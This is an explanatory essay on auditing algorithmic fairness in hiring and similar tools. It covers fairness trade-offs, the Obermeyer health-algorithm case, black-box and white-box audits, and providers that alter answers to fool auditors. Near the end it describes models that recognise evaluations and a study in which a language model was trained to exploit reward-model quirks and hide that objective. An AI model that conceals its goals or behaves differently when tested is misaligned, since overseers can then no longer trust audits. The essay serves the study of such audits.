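Chouldechova considered keeping precision equal while lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the White rate. COMPAS would then have had to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, up from 28%. She thought it might often be better to let precision differ, for example by using a separate cutoff for each group. Even small differences in precision would allow many more combinations of error rates. However, discrimination law may forbid separate cutoffs in hiring.

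Another reply is that perfect equality is the wrong goal. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure how far a tool departs from each criterion. They assume that its scores are right on average for the whole population, though not necessarily within each group. For a yes-or-no outcome, they then prove that

net miscalibration + net error imbalance = mean squared error × *D*

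Here *D* is group A's share of the people with a positive outcome minus its share of those without one. They call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

For the 2,000 applicants, *D* is 500/900 − 500/1,100, or 0.101. The true success rates are 0.60 for shortlisted applicants and 0.33 for rejected ones. Using those rates as the scores for "shortlisted" and "rejected" gives a mean squared error of 0.229, so the budget is about 0.023. Only about a fifth of it comes from the unequal false positive rates. The rest comes from a difference among rejected applicants, which the precision figures do not measure. In group A, 40% of them would have done well, compared with 27% in group B, so a "low" result is less reliable for group A.

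Better predictions reduce total unfairness, while adjustments that preserve accuracy only shift unfairness from one measure to another. In Elzayn and Goldin's experiments on the COMPAS data, methods that reduced one disparity tended to increase another, and also raised the total by making predictions worse. A small total can be misleading, however, because disparities in opposite directions cancel out. Elzayn and Goldin also acknowledge that their measures can miss unfairness that comes from faulty labels.

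Others avoid the conflict by changing one of its assumptions. Reich and Vijaykumar showed that a provider can sometimes calibrate scores within each group and still equalise the error rates of the final decisions. This is consistent with Chouldechova's result because calibrated scores do not have to produce equal precision. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) assumes that people respond to the decision rule, as applicants might by training for a job once they see that training improves their chances. Base rates can then change, and the paper proves that a suitable rule can equalise both precision and error rates. This may help someone designing a policy, but an auditor examining last year's applicants has to take their base rates as given.

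The conflict can also disappear when outcomes are not yes or no. In an example from Elzayn and Goldin, the outcome is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the tool's only input is whether someone is in the upper half. It predicts 0.75 if so and 0.25 if not. Group A makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower, and within each half, group membership is unrelated to the outcome. The predictions are calibrated for both groups, and people with the same outcome always get the same score, even though the groups' average outcomes differ greatly. This is a rather special case, and Elzayn and Goldin give conditions under which the conflict returns.

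Adding more criteria will not resolve it. The earlier results each covered a fixed combination of criteria, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends them to finite checklists of any length. It also shows that if base rates differ and a tool's inputs are stripped of all information about group, both overall and among people with the same outcome, the inputs that remain are useless for prediction.

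Somebody has to choose between calibration and equal error rates. The argument for calibration is that applicants with the same score should be equally likely to do the job well, whatever their group. Otherwise, a recruiter who notices the difference has a reason to treat them differently by group. The argument for equal error rates is that equally capable applicants should have the same chance of being selected, whatever their group. For a hiring audit, the true positive rate seems especially important, because it measures how often capable applicants are selected. Whoever orders the audit should choose the measure before seeing the results, or a provider can publish the one on which its tool looks best.

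### A disparity does not reveal its cause

Suppose an auditor is confident that a tool selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B. The tool may be marking down people from group B, but the difference could have other causes.

For example, an employer may use a tool to screen applicants for two kinds of job. The tool selects 60% of warehouse applicants and 20% of engineering applicants from either group. If 750 of 1,000 applicants from group A apply for warehouse jobs and the other 250 apply for engineering jobs, the tool selects 450 and 50 of them, or 50% overall. If 1,000 applicants from group B split evenly between the jobs, it selects 300 for warehouse jobs and 100 for engineering jobs, or 40% overall. The overall selection rates differ by 10 percentage points even though the rates within each job are the same. Equal rates within each job still don't show that the employer treated the groups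 fairly, because it may have advertised the warehouse jobs mainly to group A.

Adjusting for such factors can only partly show whether a disparity comes from discrimination. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Chouldechova found that the odds of a high COMPAS score were 2.6 times as high for Black people as for White people. After she accounted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.7 times as high. The remaining difference could reflect something she did not measure. The adjustment may also hide real discrimination, if police arrest Black people more readily and so give them longer records.

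Ferrara has developed a test for opaque rankings that looks for a link between group and rank after accounting for legitimate qualifications, but someone must still decide which qualifications are legitimate. More generally, many different causal stories can produce the same dataset, so the data alone usually cannot identify the right one, as Kusner and Loftus explain in their 2020 article *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*). Researchers also need experiments, such as changing only the name on an application, or knowledge of how the data came about.

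The base rates may be wrong. Chouldechova points out that police records show who was caught, and that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI figures she cites. Suppose that 60% of Black defendants and 60% of White defendants reoffended, and that police caught 85% of the Black reoffenders and 65% of the White ones. The records would show reoffending rates of 51% and 39%, the same as in her data. Nobody knows whether this happened in Broward County. If it did, ProPublica and Northpointe both measured errors against faulty records.

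### Parity does not prove that the data are clean

Equal selection rates can hide similar problems. Take again the recruiters who hired 30% of the qualified applicants from group A and 15% of those from group B, and suppose they hired nobody unqualified. If 20% of group A's applicants were qualified and 40% of group B's, the recruiters hired 6% of each group. A tool that copies their decisions perfectly has an impact ratio of 1, but it selects qualified applicants from group B at half the rate of those from group A.

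Ferrara describes another way that parity can mislead. A tool might lower the scores of people from one group for one feature, such as a career gap, and raise them for another. The groups' average scores are then equal, but the people with career gaps are still worse off. He suggests comparing how much each input contributes to the scores in each group, as well as the scores.

The best-known real case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra-care programmes. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm did not use race, and scored patients by predicting how much they would cost in the coming year, as a stand-in for how much care they needed. The hospital automatically identified for its programme any patient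 whose score was in the top 3%.

An auditor could have reached three different verdicts:

| Measure | Black patients | White patients | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in the top 3% of scores | about 4.5% | about 2.8% | Favours Black patients |
| Average cost among the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 | Roughly even |
| Chronic illnesses at the cutoff for the top 3% | 4.8 | 3.8 | Disadvantages Black patients |

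In the study, Black patients made up 11.9% of the records and 17.7% of those above the cutoff. These figures give an impact ratio of about 0.63, so under the four-fifths rule White patients would have seemed to be the disadvantaged group. The algorithm was also well calibrated for cost. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues mention poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors among the likely reasons. Because of this difference, the algorithm predicted cost accurately but underestimated Black patients' needs relative to those of White patients.

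The study is famous for its estimate that removing the bias would raise the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The estimate comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. They used the number of illnesses that patients actually had, which a working algorithm would have to predict. People often mistakenly credit the whole increase to a better label. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026), for instance, says it would have come from replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

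The researchers separately fitted their own models to test new labels. The Black share of the highest-risk patients was 14.1% when the model predicted total costs, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illnesses. Changing the label therefore nearly doubled the share, but the simulation had produced a much larger increase. The manufacturer confirmed the original bias in data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a model that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same score, by 84%.

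Ragnedda and Ruiu's main point, that the algorithm was "competently predicting the wrong thing", still holds. They want audits to record who chose the target, which alternatives they considered and why the proxy represents the real goal. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* discusses how the choice of inputs also matters in the same kind of patient selection. If the label is cost, adding the distance to the nearest clinic might improve the prediction simply by identifying people who struggle to get treatment.

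Obermeyer and colleagues could find the problem because they had access to internal records, including diagnoses, test results and bills. Looking for such a problem may not always take so much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* tests a method that compares possible labels using only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available, and reports that it can pick out the less biased one. But the method needs at least two labels to compare, so an employer that has recorded only managers' ratings of its staff couldn't use it.

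## Testing a system from outside: the limits of black-box audits

Obermeyer's team could look for a faulty label because it had a hospital's internal records. People who audit a hiring tool from outside seldom have such records, but they can submit applications and look at the answers. Godinot's *Thinking Out of the (Black)-Box* defines a black-box audit as one in which the auditor can query a system and see its raw predictions, and nothing else. Companies often allow no more than this, though researchers disagree about whether it is enough for a serious audit.

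### Pairs, simulated users and collected outputs

One method, older than hiring software, is to answer job adverts with pairs of invented applications that differ in a single trait and compare how often each version gets a reply. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) traces current tests of hiring tools back to these experiments. Bertrand and Mullainathan published the most famous one in 2004. They sent CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago, and the CVs with distinctively White names got about 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names.

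Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested language models in the role of employer. For each of 6,006 entry-level job postings, they made four pairs of candidates matched on education, work history, age and gender, one with a distinctively White name and the other with a distinctively Black one. Fourteen models had to answer "yes" or "no" to every candidate.

With GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, the White-named candidate alone got a yes in 953 pairs, and the Black-named candidate alone in 443. Both got the same answer in the other 22,628 pairs. The selection rate was therefore 2.1 percentage points higher for White names, (953 − 443) / 24,024, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 2.4. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap.

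Because nothing else differs within a pair, the method can measure quite small effects. It can also reveal effects that the average hides. The name changed GPT-3.5-turbo's answer in 1,396 pairs, or 5.8%, but most of these changes cancelled out. Even if a model had no average gap, names could still change the outcome of some people's applications, in both directions.

Matching candidates can hide a tool's unequal effects, though. If a tool marks down career gaps, both candidates in a pair have the same gap and lose the same points, so the tool passes the audit even if it turns away most parents returning from leave. An auditor would have to compare selection rates among real applicants to detect this. Gao and colleagues also tested bare models with one fixed set of instructions, but an employer's product may give the same model very different ones.

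Comparing pairs of single queries is of little use when a system responds to a person's history, as when a job site picks adverts based on what someone clicked last week. Auditors can recruit volunteers and record what the system shows them, but volunteers are expensive, and auditors can't vary a volunteer's age. Researchers therefore also run simulated accounts, known as sock puppets, though most of these follow simple scripts, unlike real people.

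*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which AI agents operated 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. The researchers wrote 14 personas and gave each one 80 accounts. A persona's accounts all followed the same instructions for reacting to posts, but some showed the platform a different age, gender or location. Any systematic difference in what a persona's accounts saw should therefore come from the platform's response to the profile.

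The accounts collected over 200,000 views of posts. X's algorithmic feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning content than its chronological one. Changing the profile made little difference on average, but it had effects in opposite directions for different personas. About twice as many of these effects were statistically significant as would be expected by chance, and an auditor who looked only at the average would have missed them. The findings cover only 14 invented people in one unusual month.

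The simplest method is to collect a system's outputs and count how often each kind appears. In a 2013 study, Latanya Sweeney searched for 2,184 names on sites that showed Google adverts. Adverts suggesting that the person had an arrest record came up far more often for Black-sounding names (Stanford HAI, *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI*, 2022).

Auditors can save queries by choosing them well. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) uses a small stand-in model to pick the query that would most reduce the uncertainty in a fairness estimate. In a test where GPT-4.1-mini predicted people's occupations from their biographies and scored its confidence, the estimate stabilized after fewer queries than with random sampling.

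### What a clean result leaves open

Outside testing is good at proving that a failure exists. If a tool shortlists Emily and rejects Lakisha on the same CV, and does so again when the auditor repeats the test, the auditor can see the problem without knowing how the tool works internally. Testing a random sample of applications also lets the auditor estimate the failure rate among applications of that kind, subject to sampling error.

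A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret than one that finds a failure. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), a paper on models that reveal secrets, separates three tasks: finding a failure, limiting how common failures can be, and certifying that no permitted input causes one. An auditor can do the first two with a finite sample, but the third requires covering every permitted input, by trying them all or by analysing the model itself.

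Suppose an auditor sends 3,000 matched pairs, drawn at random from the sort of applications the tool receives, and the name never changes the answer. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the bound is about 0.1%. The auditor can reasonably rule out a higher rate, but a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million decisions. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests with no failures.

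Failures may also be concentrated in a small group. Suppose one applicant in 5,000 has some unusual background and the tool fails on every one of them. The overall failure rate is 0.02%, and there is a 55% chance that the auditor's 3,000 tests include none of these applicants and so find no failures.

The bound also applies only to the kind of input the auditor sampled. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) gives an example from engineering, where designers use models to predict the results of experiments and pick promising candidates without running the experiments. Two models had almost the same failure rate in an ordinary audit, 24.7% and 25.2%. When each had to pick the best candidates, as it would in practice, one never failed and the other always did. The paper estimates that about 300 audit rounds without a failure can certify a failure rate of 1%, by the same arithmetic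 as above, but only if the rounds imitate the way people will use the model. A hiring audit therefore has to concentrate on the top-ranked applicants, who make up little of a random sample.

Some situations barely occur in the test data. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that if a situation makes up a share ε of the test inputs, *m* tests cannot establish how the system behaves in it when *m* × ε is around 1 or less. This holds even if the auditor chooses each query based on the earlier answers.

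For example, suppose one CV in 10,000 comes from someone laid off after twenty years at the same firm. With 3,000 tests, *m* × ε is 0.3, and the auditor has a 74% chance of seeing no such CV. If a local factory then closes, these people might make up a tenth of next year's applicants. Godinot's thesis concedes that audits usually assume a system's users stay much the same, and that nobody has an explicit description of who those users are. Methods for detecting changes in the users mostly catch those that someone anticipated.

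### The same answers from different causes

An auditor testing a system from outside often cannot tell why a disparity exists. With the adverts Sweeney studied, for example, Google might have targeted Black-sounding names deliberately, or people who searched for those names might have clicked on arrest adverts more often, so that the system learned to show more of them. Stanford HAI points out that her data fit either explanation.

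Even with better data, an auditor cannot always tell whether a bias comes from a system's training data or from a design choice. Suppose one provider fits its tool to old files in which recruiters had turned away people with career gaps. Another provider has good files, but its engineers subtract points for career gaps because a client wanted it. If the two tools end up with the same weights, their scores will match on every possible CV, and no number of queries can tell them apart. Yet the first provider has to find better labels, while the second only has to delete a rule.

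### If the provider alters its answers

All of this assumes that the auditor gets the same answers as ordinary users. Regulators often announce an audit in advance and work through a special interface that the company runs for them, so the company knows who is asking. Godinot describes cases in which such an interface gave inaccurate data. For instance, researchers found that TikTok's interface for researchers omitted some videos that were on its website and greatly understated how much people had engaged with videos. These may well have been errors, though reporting about Meta's advertisement archive raises the possibility of something more deliberate. Some AI models can also recognise when they are being tested, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes models as becoming "eval-aware".

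Researchers call it fairwashing when a provider makes an unfair system look fair. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, prove that an auditor who relies on a single source controlled by the provider cannot expose answers altered to meet the criterion. The argument is short. It assumes that the provider knows the queries and the criterion, and there are then two possibilities:

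1. No set of answers to these queries would meet the criterion. Then even a provider with a perfectly fair tool would fail, and the audit cannot clear anyone.
2. Some set of answers would meet it. Then an honest provider with a fair tool could have given exactly those answers, and the auditor has no way of telling the honest provider from one that altered them.

Asking more questions does not help, because the same reasoning applies to the longer list. The auditor has judged the interface but still knows nothing certain about the tool that applicants face. The proof shows only that an auditor in this position would not find out if a provider did this, not how often providers do it.

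Perhaps the auditor could at least require the provider to keep its answers consistent. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a provider that may change its model after the audit but must repeat its earlier answers if the auditor asks again. The auditor knows the general type of model and wants to know how much the gap between groups could change.

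This depends on the model's capacity, roughly the range of patterns it can fit. In a formula with a few weights, the answers already given largely determine the rest. A high-capacity model can reproduce all the recorded answers and still behave almost arbitrarily elsewhere. For a model that can fit any pattern at all, the difference between the highest and lowest possible gap is

2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested)

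The gap between two selection rates can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so without any testing the range of possible gaps has a width of 2. Testing a tenth of all possible applicants from each group narrows it only to 1.8. This width depends on how many people the auditor tests and not on which ones, so no strategy can give a better guarantee than picking them at random. The selection method in *Audit Me If You Can* is useful with an honest provider but offers no extra protection in this setting.

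Godinot and colleagues also tried 500 versions of four common kinds of model on three datasets, testing a tenth of each. On the two larger datasets, linear models and simple neural networks left little room for later change. Models with more capacity left more, though the effect was weaker in the COMPAS data. On the smallest dataset, with 395 students, even simple models left a lot of room. All of these models have far less capacity than a large language model, so the worst case is probably a reasonable guide for hiring tools built on one.

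Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate what a limited number of tests can guarantee. They let the provider change any decision that the auditor has not tested. The provider can then always widen the gap by at least

(*N* − *B*) / *s*

where *N* is the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap, *B* is the number of tests and *s* is the size of the larger group. Take the tool that shortlists 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 400 of 1,000 from group B. The relevant decisions are the 500 rejections in A and the 400 acceptances in B, so *N* is 900. If the auditor spends 300 tests entirely on these people, the gap can still grow by 600 / 1,000, from 10 percentage points to 70. A random choice of 300 applicants would include only about 135 of the 900, and leave room for a gap of about 87 points.

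With groups of equal size, no auditor can do better than the formula. More tests strengthen the guarantee, but it is complete only once the auditor has tested all 900. In their experiments, Verma and colleagues found that real models moved less than this, since they cannot follow every possible pattern.

### How few altered answers it takes

An audit can be sensitive to a handful of answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, consider 400 queries, with 200 from each group. One answer makes up 1/200 of its group's selection rate, so altering it moves the measured gap by 0.5 percentage points. Hiding one point of unfairness above the permitted limit therefore takes

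0.01 × 200 = 2 altered answers

In general, the minimum number of altered answers is the excess gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group, rounded up. If the smaller group had only 40 members, altering one answer would change the gap by 2.5 percentage points, which would be enough.

One point is well within the sampling error of such a small audit, so on its own it may not matter much. But the number of answers needed rises only in proportion to the number of points hidden, so hiding ten points would take just 20 of the 400 answers.

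The auditor can include some check queries, for which it already knows the tool's true answer. It might have got these answers through the public service, for example. If the provider alters one of them, the auditor notices. Suppose there are five, and that each has an 80% chance of looking like any other query to the provider. The chance that a given check query exposes the alteration is 0.8 × 2/400, or 0.4%. The chance that at least one of the five does is

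1 − (1 − 0.8 × 2/400)⁵ = 1 − 0.996⁵ ≈ 2%

Twenty check queries would raise the chance of detection to about 8%. Checks work better when more answers are altered, but even with 20 altered answers, five check queries would succeed only about 18% of the time, which is still not much of a deterrent.

### Defences and what each has to assume

Every known defence either gives the auditor something the provider does not control or commits the provider to something it cannot later change. Each also relies on an assumption that someone has to check.

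| Defence | What the auditor gains | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Private prior knowledge | Cases with known correct answers | The answers are right, an honest tool would mostly agree with them, and the provider does not know them |
| A second source | A view of what ordinary users get | The provider does not treat the auditor differently there, and the auditor knows how often the sources differ for innocent reasons |
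| Hidden queries | Answers that the provider fixed before the audit, without learning which ones count | The full set of queries resembles real use, and the auditor has good check queries |
| Cryptographic proof | Proof that a model meets the criterion, without access to the model | The provider cooperates, the computation is affordable, and the proof covers the model in use |
| Secure hardware | Confirmation of which program produced the answers | The chip's manufacturer is trustworthy, and the provider runs the tool on such chips |

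Prior knowledge is the easiest to obtain. The auditor collects cases with known answers and becomes suspicious if the tool gets too many wrong. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, prove that this gives no protection if the provider knows what the auditor expects, so the auditor cannot rely on a public dataset.

Even private cases have limits. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits with 100 to 5,000 queries, using photographs of celebrities and US census data on employment. In one of the four tasks shown, recognising a smile, the unfairness a provider could hide fell towards zero as queries increased. Unmanipulated models rarely make mistakes on this task, so the auditor can set a strict limit on errors. In the other three tasks, a provider could still hide some unfairness at every number of queries tested. Hiring looks more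 like those three, because honest recruiters often disagree about whom to shortlist and the auditor would have to tolerate many "errors". If the known answers come from past hiring decisions, they may also contain the bias in those decisions.

An auditor can address the proof about single sources by adding a second source. For a hiring tool, the obvious choice is the website where everybody applies. The auditor can send invented applications there, as in the matched-pair experiments, and compare the results with those from the special interface. The two sources will rarely match exactly. For example, the interface might have a field for gender when the website only has one for a name.

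In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources*, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that the auditor can live with such differences if it knows how common they are. They inferred gender from French first names, which works 94.2% of the time. In 127 comparisons, an honest provider would then produce about seven mismatches, and a number well above that is evidence of alteration. In their simulation, 127 comparisons out of a total budget of 750 queries detected the alteration 70% of the time, and about 340 detected it practically always. (The formula printed in the paper gives almost 100% for the smaller number too, so the 70% is hard to explain.)

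The simulated tool had an impact ratio of only 0.24, and many of its answers had to be altered before it appeared to meet the four-fifths rule. A tool that narrowly failed the rule would need fewer altered answers and would be harder to catch. The paper also proves that the auditor must not take the expected number of mismatches from the provider's own data, because the comparison loses its value if the provider can influence that number.

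### What hidden queries guarantee

The third defence is the main proposal in the 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues. It has three steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of possible applicants.
2. The provider records the tool's answer for every one of them and sends the auditor a digital fingerprint of the list, so that it cannot change the answers later.
3. The auditor reads the answers for a random sample. It uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for looking up an entry in a database without the database's owner learning which entry it was.

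Looking up an answer was quick, taking about a millisecond in a small database and under four seconds in an 8-gigabyte one. The auditor also sees no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which matters to a provider with trade secrets.

The provider no longer knows which answers will count, so it would have to alter more of them to be confident of passing. The paper's theorem puts a number on this. To pass with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to alter

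(excess gap + √(2 ln(4/δ) / *n*)) × *N*

answers, where *n* is the size of the smaller group in the sample and *N* its size in the full set. Suppose the full set has 2,000 applicants and the auditor reads 400, with equal groups in both. For an excess of one point and a 95% chance of passing, the formula gives (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or 220 altered answers instead of 2. The five check queries would then catch the provider with probability 1 − (1 − 0.8 × 220/2,000)⁵, or about 37%. (This works only if the permitted gap is at least 21 points. Under a stricter limit, the theorem promises a 95% chance of passing for no number of alterations.)

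But the theorem shows only that 220 altered answers are enough, not that a provider needs that many, although the paper in places calls the figure a lower bound. An auditor needs to know the smallest number that could work, which may be far lower. Altering ten answers would already bring the gap in the full set down to the limit, and a random sample from it could then pass up to about half the time. Ten in 2,000 is the same proportion as two in 400, so the five check queries would again catch this only about 2% of the time. The 37% figure applies to a provider that insists on being nearly certain to pass, and the auditor can't assume that the provider will.

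The paper's experiments have a similar weakness. In them, hiding the queries appears to roughly double the chance of detection. For race in the COMPAS data, with 20 check queries, it rises from 37% to 60%. However, the figures for the ordinary audit are for a provider that hides half of its gap, while those for the hidden-query audit correspond to removing the whole gap. Much of the doubling comes from that difference. Hiding the queries does help, because it stops a provider from tailoring its answers to the 400 people in the sample, but it has not yet been proved how much harder this makes it to pass the audit unfairly.

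The method also needs many people from each group. In a dataset of online posts where the smallest language group made up 8%, even 50 check queries had less than a 3% chance of detecting anything.

### Proofs, chips and trust in the auditor

A cryptographic proof can in principle give a much firmer guarantee. With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can convince an auditor that a statement about its model is true without revealing the model. Researchers have built such proofs to show that a decision tree was trained fairly, and that a system is fair on the data it receives in use. The second kind is especially useful because it covers the system while it is making decisions about applicants. Godinot and colleagues note that these methods usually need the provider's active help and can take a lot of computation, and *Leveraging Imperfect Sources* adds that current regulation does not support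 them.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) tries to reduce the auditor's share of the work. The model's owner runs the many evaluations needed to support a statistical claim, and the auditor checks only a few. This could help when each evaluation requires an expert's judgement, as it might with CVs. But the claim applies to a fixed model, so someone still has to establish that the owner has not replaced it.

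An auditor can also use secure hardware to check that the same version of a program serves both auditors and applicants. A protected part of a chip runs the program and confirms which program it ran. The auditor then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the provider has to run the program on suitable machines, which regulators may find hard to require.

These defences all assume an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) examines what happens when an auditor colludes with the platform. Hiding the queries from the platform achieves little if the auditor passes them on.

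Le Merrer and Tredan (2026) argue in *Fade to grey* that an auditor who knows more about a model, such as its type or training data, generally needs fewer queries but depends more on what the provider chooses to disclose. They recommend that auditors assume as little as possible and verify the rest by outside means, such as legal powers to obtain data from the provider's servers.

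## What access to the model, its data and its makers adds

An auditor who can only submit CVs to a hiring tool often cannot tell whether its bias came from its training data or from a rule an engineer wrote. With access to the code and the old files, the auditor could probably find out within a day.

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access. Each opens up questions that auditors cannot settle by querying the system:

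| Access | What the auditor gets | A question about a hiring tool that it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs and sees outputs | Does changing the name on a CV change the result? |
| Grey-box | Also sees some internal values, such as the probabilities behind an answer | How close did a rejected applicant come to the cutoff? |
| White-box | Sees all the weights and internal calculations, and can retrain the model | Is there a rare kind of CV on which the tool fails and which nobody thought to test? |
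| Outside-the-box | Sees training data, code, documents, internal test results and details of use, and may get help from staff | Where did a bias come from, and did the provider know about it? |

Grey-box access can reveal differences in score that yes-or-no answers don't show. Suppose a tool scores two matched CVs at 0.58 and 0.52 and shortlists everyone above 0.50. A black-box test records no difference, but an employer who sets the cutoff at 0.55 would reject the second applicant.

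With white-box access, an auditor can also work out how the model treats inputs they never test. In a simple scoring formula, the score *p* changes with an input *x*ⱼ at the rate *p*(1 − *p*)*w*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ is that input's weight. If the weight on each year out of work is −0.8, an extra year lowers a score of 0.5 by about 0.2. The auditor can calculate this from the model file without submitting any CVs. The file also shows the weight on a very rare feature, which 3,000 random tests could easily miss.

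In a neural network, no single weight has such a clear meaning, but a computer can still calculate the gradient, which is how the score would respond to a small change in any input. An auditor can start with an ordinary CV, make the change that lowers the score most, and repeat until the tool gives an absurd result. Words cannot change by tiny amounts, so for text the program uses the gradient to pick promising substitutions and then tests them. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks are slower versions of the same method, which estimate the gradient from a large number of queries.

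An auditor can also train a copy of the model a little further to see whether bad behaviour returns, since this can undo much of what its makers did to suppress it. Another option is to check what information the model carries internally. If no classifier can recover applicants' gender from the model's internal activity, that is better evidence that the tool ignores gender than a few hundred clean test results, but it is not proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

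Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three kinds, and an auditor with only documents and data cannot run the tool. This matters because, as Cen and Alur explain in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, engineers can fit very different models to the same data, so the training data alone are rarely enough to determine how a model behaves.

### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits fall short in several ways. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and must guess which ones matter. They cannot study components separately, so they may not notice that a filter added after the model is hiding the model's bias. A system can pass simple statistical tests despite flawed reasoning, especially if its developer knows the tests. Explanations inferred from queries are often unreliable, and a list of failures does little to help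 engineers fix the cause.

They also worry that a weak audit can create trust the system has not earned. They therefore want auditors to state what access they had, and to have more access wherever the public needs closer scrutiny.

Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician whose company audits algorithms, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) on her blog, mathbabe. She argues that an audit should determine whether something is going wrong, and that whoever fixes it should find out why. An auditor who also sold repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only those that are easy to fix. She does not care how a system reasons as long as it consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests. She says she doesn't need to guess at inputs, because she uses all the historical data she can get on how the system treated real people.

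Records of real decisions come from the company that uses the system, and an outsider with only query access would not have them. Casper and colleagues would count much of this as outside-the-box access. O'Neil's own example, an algorithm that treated patients badly, was also discovered through a hospital's internal records, which Obermeyer and colleagues studied. So she is defending audits without access to the model's internals, which is a more modest position than her title suggests.

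Cen and Alur take a position between the two. They list several advantages of black-box audits, which protect the company's trade secrets, work on any kind of model, and let the auditor repeat a test cheaply after every update or try situations that have not yet arisen. They compare these audits to crash-testing a car without taking it apart. But black-box audits cannot establish what the developers intended, whether they followed good practice, or how the system reached a decision, which someone contesting a rejection may want to know. In a later version, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), they conclude that auditors should get at least black-box access, and offer a framework for deciding how much more to grant.

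Their early version overstates the case when it says that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. A provider can alter the answers it gives an auditor, and the model may respond differently to different people. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the person seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but they are a problem for anyone who relies on queries alone.

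Cen and Alur also consider whether an auditor should presume that a tool complies with the law when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose that the law permits a gap of up to 15 percentage points between groups, and an audit of 100 applicants per group finds a gap of 10, with a 95% interval from −4 to 24. The data are consistent with gaps both below and above 15, so the tool passes if the auditor presumes that it complies and fails if the auditor presumes that it does not. With 1,000 applicants per group and the same rates, the interval runs from 6 to 14, and the tool passes under either presumption. A provider with a compliant tool therefore has a good reason to hand over more data if the auditor presumes non-compliance, and much less reason if the auditor presumes compliance.

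Most of the dispute depends on what the auditor wants to claim. To say that an employer's tool shortlisted women less often last year, the auditor needs the employer's records but not the model's weights, and O'Neil is right about such claims. To say that the tool has no serious hidden failure, the auditor needs more than records and queries, and for a large model even the weights may not be enough. To say that the provider took reasonable care, the auditor needs documents and access to people. O'Neil would leave somebody else to find the causes of a problem, but that person would need the access that Casper and colleagues are asking for.

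### Teams searching for a hidden objective

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested the value of access directly. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, they trained a language model to pursue a secret aim and asked four teams to find it.

The aim concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these quirks, and it began to exploit others too, without being rewarded for it. Finally, they trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

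Four teams had three days to find a model's hidden objective, without being told what it was or how the model had been trained. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found it. The fourth, which could only send queries and had no training data, did not.

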